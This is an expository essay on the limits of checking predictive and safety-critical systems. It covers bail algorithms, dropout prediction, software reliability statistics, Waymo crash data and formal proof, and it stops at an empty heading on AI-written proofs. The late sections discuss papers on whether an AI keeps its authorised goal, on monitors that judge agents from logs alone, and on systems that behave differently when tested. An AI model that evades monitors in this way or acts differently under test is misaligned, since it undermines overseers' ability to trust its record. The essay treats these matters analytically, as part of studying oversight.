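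Even when people agree on a standard, their records may not follow it. If a hospital's records show half as much depression among men as among women, men may be depressed less often, or doctors may miss it more often in men. In the second case, a program trained on the records would repeat the doctors' mistakes and still look accurate when checked against them. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that nobody can distinguish such explanations using observational data alone. This limit is a practical one, because the hospital could find out by having specialists interview a random sample of men and women in the same way.

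### Defendants whom the judge jailed

Suppose a judge decides which of 1,000 defendants to release before trial. She releases 700, and 84 of them (12%) fail to return to court. An algorithm that reads the same files would also release 700. Of those, the judge released 600, 60 of whom failed to return, and jailed the other 100.

Nobody knows what those 100 would have done, because they were in jail. If all would have returned, the algorithm's failure rate would be 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. If none would have, it would be 160 out of 700, or 22.9%. The judge's 12% lies between these figures, so the data can't show whether she or the algorithm chooses better.

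The judge and the algorithm agree about 800 of the defendants. Each would also release 100 people whom the other would detain. Of the judge's 100, 24 failed to return, so the algorithm is better if fewer than 24 of its 100 would have failed to return.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "labels" are the recorded outcomes, and they are selective because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded. Hiring has the same problem, since an employer sees how well someone does in the job only if it hires them.

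Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients whose recordings look abnormal, a program that reads the recordings may seem to catch every case, because the cases it misses are among the patients nobody tested.

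The outcomes of released defendants can't reliably fill the gap for jailed defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record, because the judge also saw the defendants in court. She may have released one man because his sister promised to drive him to the trial, and jailed another with an identical file because he said he was leaving the country. An evaluator who assumed that both men were equally likely to return would make the algorithm look better than it is. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations.

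An evaluator can instead report a range, as in the example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for some error measures. It gets single figures by also assuming that the judge's choice reveals nothing about a defendant's risk beyond what is in the file, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Neither assumption seems safe in a court.

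### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others, and courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and a more lenient judge in the same court releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants. Researchers let the algorithm choose 200 of the 900 to jail, which leaves 700. All 700 really went free, so the researchers can look up what they did. If 63 failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 9%, compared with the strict judge's 12%.

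Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of defendants, so this comparison is fair even if the judges noticed things that are not in the files. It tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions. In one simulation, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

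Judges may have aims that the algorithm's prediction leaves out, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups equally, so a judge who seems to predict badly might be pursuing one of these instead. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This weakens the defense that the judges had other aims.

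These gains come from simulations, and real judges may not follow an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that only shows its judges the recommendations may therefore benefit much less than the simulations suggest.

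If every judge would jail a person, comparing judges cannot show what that person would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such people never appear in the data. A court could find out by releasing a few of them at random, but hardly anyone would accept that for a man accused of several murders. A bank can run this kind of test more easily, by lending small sums to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse and treating any losses as the price of the information.

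### Predictions that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that anyone could make valid economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reason was that a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome. Researchers now call such predictions performative.

Other scholars replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast. For example, suppose drivers at a bridge will wait 40 minutes if the radio predicts no delay, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten the wait by a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes would be wrong because it would leave the bridge clear, but a forecast of 20 minutes would produce a 20-minute wait. In principle, an accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

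A forecast that comes true may still do harm. A bank might predict that certain borrowers have a 5% chance of defaulting, charge them low interest and find that 5% default. If it had predicted 30% and charged them much more, the higher payments might have raised the default rate to 30%. Both predictions would be accurate, so a bank that charged the higher rate and checked only accuracy would not discover that the rate had caused most of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that even when predictions influence outcomes, forecasters can always find ones that match those outcomes statistically, but it warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

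Retraining the bank's model might not help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers train a model and using it changes the population it makes predictions about. If the bank charges these borrowers high interest, more of them may default, which would make them look risky in the next year's data.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the purpose of a medical prediction is often to prevent what it predicts. If a program warns that a patient is developing sepsis and prompt treatment stops it, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the predictions from staff for a while, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis scores. That shows how accurate the predictions are, but not whether patients do better when staff see them. The hospital could test that by choosing at random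 which wards see the scores.

### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race. Schools were supposed to use its scores to decide whom to help first.

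Pupils graduate about five to eight years after they are scored, so the system is slow to evaluate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of such a system's long-term effects. It came out in the year the programme ended and used records of more than 200,000 pupils.

The system predicted graduation well. Nearly 97% of pupils it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. It assigned these ratings by dividing a continuous score at fixed cutoffs, so the researchers could test whether the ratings helped anyone by comparing pupils just on either side of the high-risk cutoff. These pupils are almost the same, apart from the rating the school sees. If high-risk ratings lead to useful help, pupils just inside the high-risk category should graduate more often than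 those just outside it.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated that a higher-risk rating raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the rating may have had no benefit. The study shows that after about a decade of fairly accurate predictions, nobody could tell whether the system had achieved its purpose. It doesn't prove that the system failed, because the real effect could be a 5% rise, which would be well worth having, and the method can miss benefits to pupils whose scores were far from a cut-off.

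One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines and did not systematically collect data on how they helped pupils. The lack of systematic data was part of what made the system hard to evaluate.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools hardly needed individual predictions. Facts about a pupil's school and district, such as budget and size, would have identified a group of pupils at least as suitable for help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told the news outlet The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would offer a more "actionable" way to improve graduation. The researchers warn that the same may not be true in very different places, such as New York City.

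Evaluators who can't wait for graduation can look at earlier signs, such as attendance. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014, in which about half of 73 schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Better attendance may lead to more graduations, but neither trial lasted long enough to show whether it does.

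### Whether to presume that predictive systems are illegitimate

Cases like Wisconsin's raise the question of who should have to produce the evidence. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, put the burden on developers and on the organisations that use their tools. They object to a practice they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They think people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid seven flaws:

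- a correct prediction may lead to a bad decision;
- what the system predicts may differ from what people care about;
- the people it judges may differ from those in its training data;
- much of what happens to people is hard to predict by any method;
- technical adjustments can't remove unfairness between groups;
- letting people contest decisions uses up much of the time the system saves;
- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

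Wang and colleagues illustrate unsuitable training data with a tool that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted the tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds led to too many detentions there. Their example of changed behaviour is a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys. Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys.

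They also imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of whether each applicant will have an accident. The state has no data on drivers under 16, because nobody that young could get a licence. This is another case of selective labels, and the state would know least about the people it was newly allowing to drive.

Wang and colleagues examined eight prominent systems, including the COMPAS tool for courts and HireVue's hiring platform, and found evidence of all seven flaws in each. But some of the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because the developers had disclosed little. The lack of disclosure is a good reason to demand more, but the evidence doesn't establish that every system has every flaw.

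Jon Kleinberg and others argue that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no policy decision where officials could choose the best action without studying causes. Bail seems close to the umbrella case, since a defendant in jail can't skip his trial, but a text message might have been enough to bring him to court.

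Another argument is that the alternatives to machine learning are no better tested. Wang and colleagues discuss a paper by Johnson and Zhang, who complain that the rules for government programmes often have vague goals and that nobody tests whether they work. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test such rules, and that simple formulas can often match machine learning's accuracy. This is true, but if only machine learning has to be shown to work, officials will use untested rules by default. It would be fairer to require evidence for whatever method is in use, starting with the decisions that can hurt people most.

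The Wisconsin study supports the claim that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. It also found that DEWS sorted pupils fairly well, which counts against assuming that social outcomes are too hard to predict. The field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs suggests that some developers can meet the burden of proof, since the people chosen with the algorithm's help were more productive. It therefore seems more reasonable to presume against such systems, and let evidence overturn that presumption, than to ban them.

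### Programs written to find unknown answers

People often write a program because they don't know the answer it will give. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if nobody had a practical way to tell whether its output was correct. One remedy she discussed is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently for the same task. The tester gives both programs the same input, and if their answers differ, at least one is wrong. Both may still be wrong when they agree, for instance because both teams misread the same formula.

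Metamorphic testing takes less work because it needs only one program. The tester runs the program again on a changed input and checks whether the two answers are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If all the roads are two-way, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A, so the tester can check whether the program's two answers match without knowing the correct distance.

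The paper includes a program with a realistic mistake. Whenever the program reaches a new place, it replaces the distances it has already found with distances through that place, even if the old ones were shorter. For example, suppose three villages are joined by a 1 km road from A to B, a 5 km road from B to C and a 3 km road from A to C. Starting from A, the program first visits B, which is nearest, then replaces the direct 3 km to C with the 6 km through B and reports 6 km. Starting from C, it goes to A first and correctly reports 3 km. The two answers disagree, so the tester knows there is a fault.

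With three villages, anyone could find the fault by looking at a map, but the same test works on a network of a million roads. It would not work on a network with one-way streets, where the distances in the two directions can differ. Chen and colleagues suggest another test for such a network. If the program's shortest route from A to C passes through B, its shortest distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to its distance from A to C.

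A faulty program can still pass both of these tests, for example if it doubles every distance. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) adds that good relations are hard to find, and that testers mostly have to choose them by hand using their knowledge of the subject.

The employer can also run a metamorphic test on the applicant ranker by changing only an applicant's surname and checking that their rank stays the same. But a program that ranked people by the date they applied would always pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the ranker identifies good applicants.

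### What stays uncheckable

A system that affects everyone at once may leave no unaffected group for comparison. A hospital can hide sepsis scores from half its wards, but an economist can't publish a forecast to only half an economy. Evaluators may learn something from other countries or earlier years, though these will differ in many ways besides the forecast. Evidence may also come too late for anyone now alive to use, as with the buried waste, or require an experiment that nobody should run, such as releasing people whom every judge considers dangerous. Very rare failures are similarly hard to check. These are all practical limits, but some may be permanent.

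It is often impossible, even in principle, to check a single decision against an outcome. A man in jail can't prove that he would have returned to court, however strong the evidence that the algorithm chooses well on average. Like the woman whose loan application the bank refused, he needs reasons he can challenge, for instance by showing that his file contains a mistake.

Checking outcomes cannot settle what people should aim for. A rejected job applicant who thinks the firm should value honesty more than sales has no reason to accept its ranking of applicants just because the ranking predicts sales.

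## How much a run of successful tests can show

Very rare failures are hard to test for because a system that almost never fails and one that fails slightly too often can both run for years without trouble. A tester can use probability theory to calculate how many successes are needed to tell them apart.

### The rule of three

Suppose an emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant is required to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 would pass 100 simulated emergencies in a row 90% of the time, so 100 successes would be poor evidence that a system meets the requirement. It would pass 1,000 in a row 37% of the time, and 2,995 in a row just under 5% of the time.

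After 2,995 successful tests and no failures, testers say they have 95% confidence that the failure probability *p* is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass all 2,995 tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before testing.

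The same calculation works for any bound. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tester who runs that many trials would expect three failures from a system right at the bound, so seeing none is surprising enough to rule out a failure rate that high. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, a single failure raises the total number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700.

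### Aircraft software

Designers of airliners commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer running day and night, or about 340 years on a thousand computers.

Butler and Finelli, both then at NASA, described this difficulty in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their main example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

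Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so it takes longer to find. They calculated that even if six such programs kept improving at the same pace, finding the last bug that mattered would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

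Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. At very low failure rates, such an experiment would take too long to run. If versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, Butler and Finelli estimate that testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

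Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach the stricter target in about 16 months. Flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, would take over a million years.

Testers can sometimes establish a failure rate, especially when they need only moderate reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can do this in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that standards are unlikely to require it because it is often impractical, so engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

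### What to expect after a clean record

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if people know only that a system has run for some time without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing.

The derivation assumes that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). To represent ignorance, it treats every possible value of λ as equally plausible at the start. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes's theorem (the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence) makes each value's plausibility proportional to e^(−λ*t*), so high rates lose most of their plausibility. Averaging the chance of surviving *s* more hours over these values, weighted by plausibility, gives *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*), which is one half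 when *s* equals *t*.

The prediction is more encouraging for short periods. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one is 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or 99%. That reliability would be fine for a program that recommends films, but few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of catastrophic failure. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would take 10 billion hours without a failure.

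The 50% figure depends on how one represents ignorance. Another common choice gives 71%, which is still far too low for an aircraft. A more serious objection is that engineers rarely know so little. They may know that the same team's last five systems worked well, or have a proof of part of the program. Such knowledge can justify a better prediction, but the extra confidence then comes from that knowledge, not from the clean record.

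### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to do this. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

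Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe through test driving alone before selling them. Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached their first figure by carrying paying passengers. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

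| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The intervals have narrowed as Waymo has driven more miles. At 71.1 million miles, which it reached in 2025, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes, 71% fewer than expected, with an interval of about 59% to 80% for the reduction.

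Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The absence of serious crashes in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer, because human drivers would have had about ten there.

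### Disputes over the human benchmark

The counts of Waymo's crashes are fairly reliable, because federal rules require companies to report them. The figures for human drivers are harder to establish, because many drivers never report their crashes. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

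Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting seems fair, since busy streets have more crashes, but it matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is over three times the one for Phoenix. The data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because those people are on its roads. It is less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home. A crash rate for drivers like her is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

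The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports companies had filed and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the number of crashes.

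Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but the researchers would have to have missed more than two-thirds of the qualifying crashes for Waymo to be no better than human drivers. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. In San Francisco they found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, so both may be right, but it would be unwise to quote either as Waymo's general safety advantage in the city.

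IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor the cars as they spread. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its competitors presumably know theirs but don't publish it, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash per mile and, in practice, can't check how safe they are.

### Whether the cars prevent deaths

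Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the company would still be slightly short of the mileage needed to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that. If one of its three most serious crashes was fatal, it would need about 435 million miles. The national rate also isn't a fair benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

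The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference assumes that about the same share of serious crashes are fatal whether a machine or a person is driving. Human drivers kill people largely by speeding, drinking and not paying attention, which the cars are designed to avoid. But a machine might have a rare fault of its own that kills people more often than it injures them, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry and hitting it at full speed.

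Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The simulations can't show how many new deaths the cars would cause, because every crash in the sample came from human driving. The evidence for fewer injuries is therefore strong, but the evidence for fewer deaths is only suggestive, because no record of deaths supports it yet.

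### When the calculation applies

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. A car that drives the same quiet street 3,000 times has in effect repeated one test, and its success there is little evidence that it can handle a busy junction.

The test inputs must also be representative of those the system will meet in real use. Waymo's cities have little snow, so its record is no evidence of how its cars would drive in Minneapolis in January. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts make a similar point about the cars driving only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The assumption that tests represent real use fails more badly when an opponent chooses the inputs, as in missile defence, or when a system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

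Somebody must also recognise each failure. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

The assumption software companies most often break is that the system stays the same. A test record applies only to the version tested, so after 3,000 successful trials, a tester who wants the same confidence in an updated version from testing alone must run 3,000 more.

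Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable comparisons, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. This is reasonable for estimating how much good the fleet has done so far. Predicting how the next release will do also requires assuming that Waymo will keep catching its mistakes before release as well as it has until now.

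The evidence for that assumption grows with the number of releases, not the number of miles. Suppose a company has released 30 updates and none was dangerous. If we treat each update as a trial, we can say by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a dangerous update is below about 10%. The company can improve on this by testing each update separately, as Waymo says it does, but confidence in a new release then depends partly on how good those tests are.

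### Using other evidence to shorten the tests

Simulation can supply trials much faster than road or flight tests. A million simulated aircraft running at normal speed would accumulate 3 billion flying hours in about four months. This weakens the argument that testing would take too long, since Butler and Finelli were thinking of expensive physical systems and doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies.

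However, the simulator would have to include every hazard that matters, at about the right frequency. If it left out a combination of ice and sensor faults that brings down an aircraft once in ten million hours, the software could pass the simulated test without a failure and still fail in real flight a hundred times as often as allowed. Showing that no such hazard is missing would take a very long record of real flights, or a good argument for why the simulator's designers could not have overlooked one.

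Engineers can also take into account what they already know about a system. Safety claims are rarely certain, so Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain part of them and want that judgement to be treated formally (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert makes only a limited statement about a system. Assessors then assume the worst about everything the statement leaves open, and update on the test results.

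For the shutdown system, an expert might be 90% sure that it fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 emergencies. The most pessimistic reading of this is a 90% chance that it fails exactly that often and a 10% chance that it fails just over 1 time in 1,000, which would be unacceptable. The odds that it is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1. Each successful test raises them slightly, because the better system is slightly more likely to pass. After about 830 successes, the odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, so the expert's opinion has saved more than 2,000 tests.

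The saving depends heavily on how sure the expert was. If she had been only 50% sure, the same method would require about 3,270 tests, more than the rule of three requires. If she had been 95% sure, it would require none, and the claim would rest entirely on her opinion. For the aircraft target, even 90% confidence that the true rate is ten times better than necessary would leave about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years on one computer.

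The expert's 90% confidence therefore needs its own evidence. She might base it on a proof, on the way the team worked or on how similar systems have performed. Assessors could also check whether experts who claim to be 90% sure are right about nine times in ten. Given enough systems and enough tests of each, they could do this for shutdown systems that must work 999 times in 1,000, but not for systems with a required failure rate of one in a billion hours, because for most of those nobody will ever learn whether the expert was right.

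## How far formal proof reaches

Tests alone cannot establish that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but a proof might justify part of the confidence needed, because it covers every input. Some people believe that mathematics rules out such proofs for software. They usually have in mind two theorems about programs that check other programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

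In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. His argument supposes that somebody has written such a checker, then uses it to build a program that it gets wrong. In modern terms, it goes like this:

1. Call the checker H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always answers "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right.
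2. Write a program D that reads the text of a program and asks H what that program does when its input is its own text.
3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Give D its own text. If H says that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H says that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends this to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "launch". For any program P and input, a tester could write a program Q that runs P on that input, throws away whatever P prints, and then prints "launch". Q prints "launch" exactly when P stops, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

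So every checker fails on some program, either by answering wrongly or by never answering. Rice's theorem still allows people to prove things about individual programs. The proof about adding odd numbers, for example, settled what one program does for every positive whole number. A checker may also answer "don't know". A company that rejects every program its checker can't prove safe will turn away some safe programs, but it can avoid ever using an unsafe one.

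Nobody has proved that certain short programs stop for every input. One of them starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. But engineers who need a proof can usually avoid writing such a loop.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always stops. Its inputs take up a finite number of bits, so somebody could in principle try them all, but this would take too much computation. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the programs Turing considered, though its developers can limit how long those programs run.

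### Two recent impossibility claims

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply Turing's argument to an AI system's goals. They imagine a system that pursues its authorised goal while simulating a program step by step, and switches to a different goal if the program stops. The system keeps its original goal forever only if the program never stops, and no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether it will keep that goal.

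The theorem is correct, but according to the paper's supplement, it doesn't cover finite periods, restricted classes of system or checkers that may abstain. Developers would choose those cases, since they don't have to build an AI that changes its goal when a simulated program stops. The main text nevertheless concludes that people must check systems during operation because complete certification in advance is impossible. Such checks are sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular system needs them.

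The proof also doesn't show that the checker must be human, since a person would have to solve the halting problem too. Li and colleagues concede that that claim would need a separate argument. Their case for human judgement rests mainly on who has the authority to set an AI's goals.

A simpler and more useful result in the paper is that if two situations leave identical records, and the system did the right thing in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. For example, a coding agent has to update a particular service and reaches it through an alias. If the alias points to the wrong service, the agent's logs may look exactly as they would if it pointed to the right one. A more sophisticated monitor could not detect the error from those logs, but anyone could detect it by looking up the alias.

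Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a bolder claim using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

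The paper treats a system's input, its output and the policy it must obey as one long string. It proves that, above some level of complexity, no sound proof system can prove that a string both complies with the policy and is that complex. Suppose a proof system could prove that some string complies and has a complexity above a million bits. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found such a proof, and print the string. That program might need only a few thousand bits, so the string's complexity would be a few thousand bits at most, which contradicts the proof.

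This is sound, but only because the statement includes a claim about the string's complexity. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant string above a given complexity, which doesn't follow. A verifier has to prove only that the string complies, not that it is complex. If the policy is that a car's planned speed must not exceed 30 miles an hour, the string may include a camera image full of random noise that makes it extremely complex, but the verifier can ignore the image and read the speed.

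The paper recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead. If its conclusion were true, though, some of those proofs couldn't exist, because a fixed checker accepts only proofs in a fixed system. A weaker conclusion does hold, which is that for some policies no verifier can certify every compliant output. One such policy requires the output to be a program that never prints "launch". This limit follows from Turing's work on undecidability, not from the complexity of the output.

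### What proofs have achieved for ordinary software

Theory allows proofs about particular programs, but the work involved limits how large a program people can verify in practice. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others may do. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) described a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. In the process, the team found more than 140 bugs in the C code.

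The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Within those assumptions the kernel has done well, including as part of the software on the helicopter that withstood attack in the US programme. But the kernel has only 8,700 lines of code, less than half as many as the program that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever verify, and about a thousandth of the number the Pentagon's study estimated for missile defence.

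CompCert, a compiler for the C language, allowed an unusually direct comparison between proved and unproved code. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that CompCert's translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues applied the pseudo-oracle method on a large scale by generating random programs, running them through several compilers and checking whether the compiled programs gave different results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

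The researchers also found mistakes in CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not cover. One came from the formal model of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. About six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no wrong translation in the proved middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many bugs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give a client the wrong result. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

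In both the compiler and the distributed systems, the proofs removed the kind of error they addressed, and the remaining errors were in the assumptions and the unproved code. A buyer who hears that a system is "verified" should therefore ask which parts the proof covers, and testers should concentrate on the rest.

### Proofs written by AI

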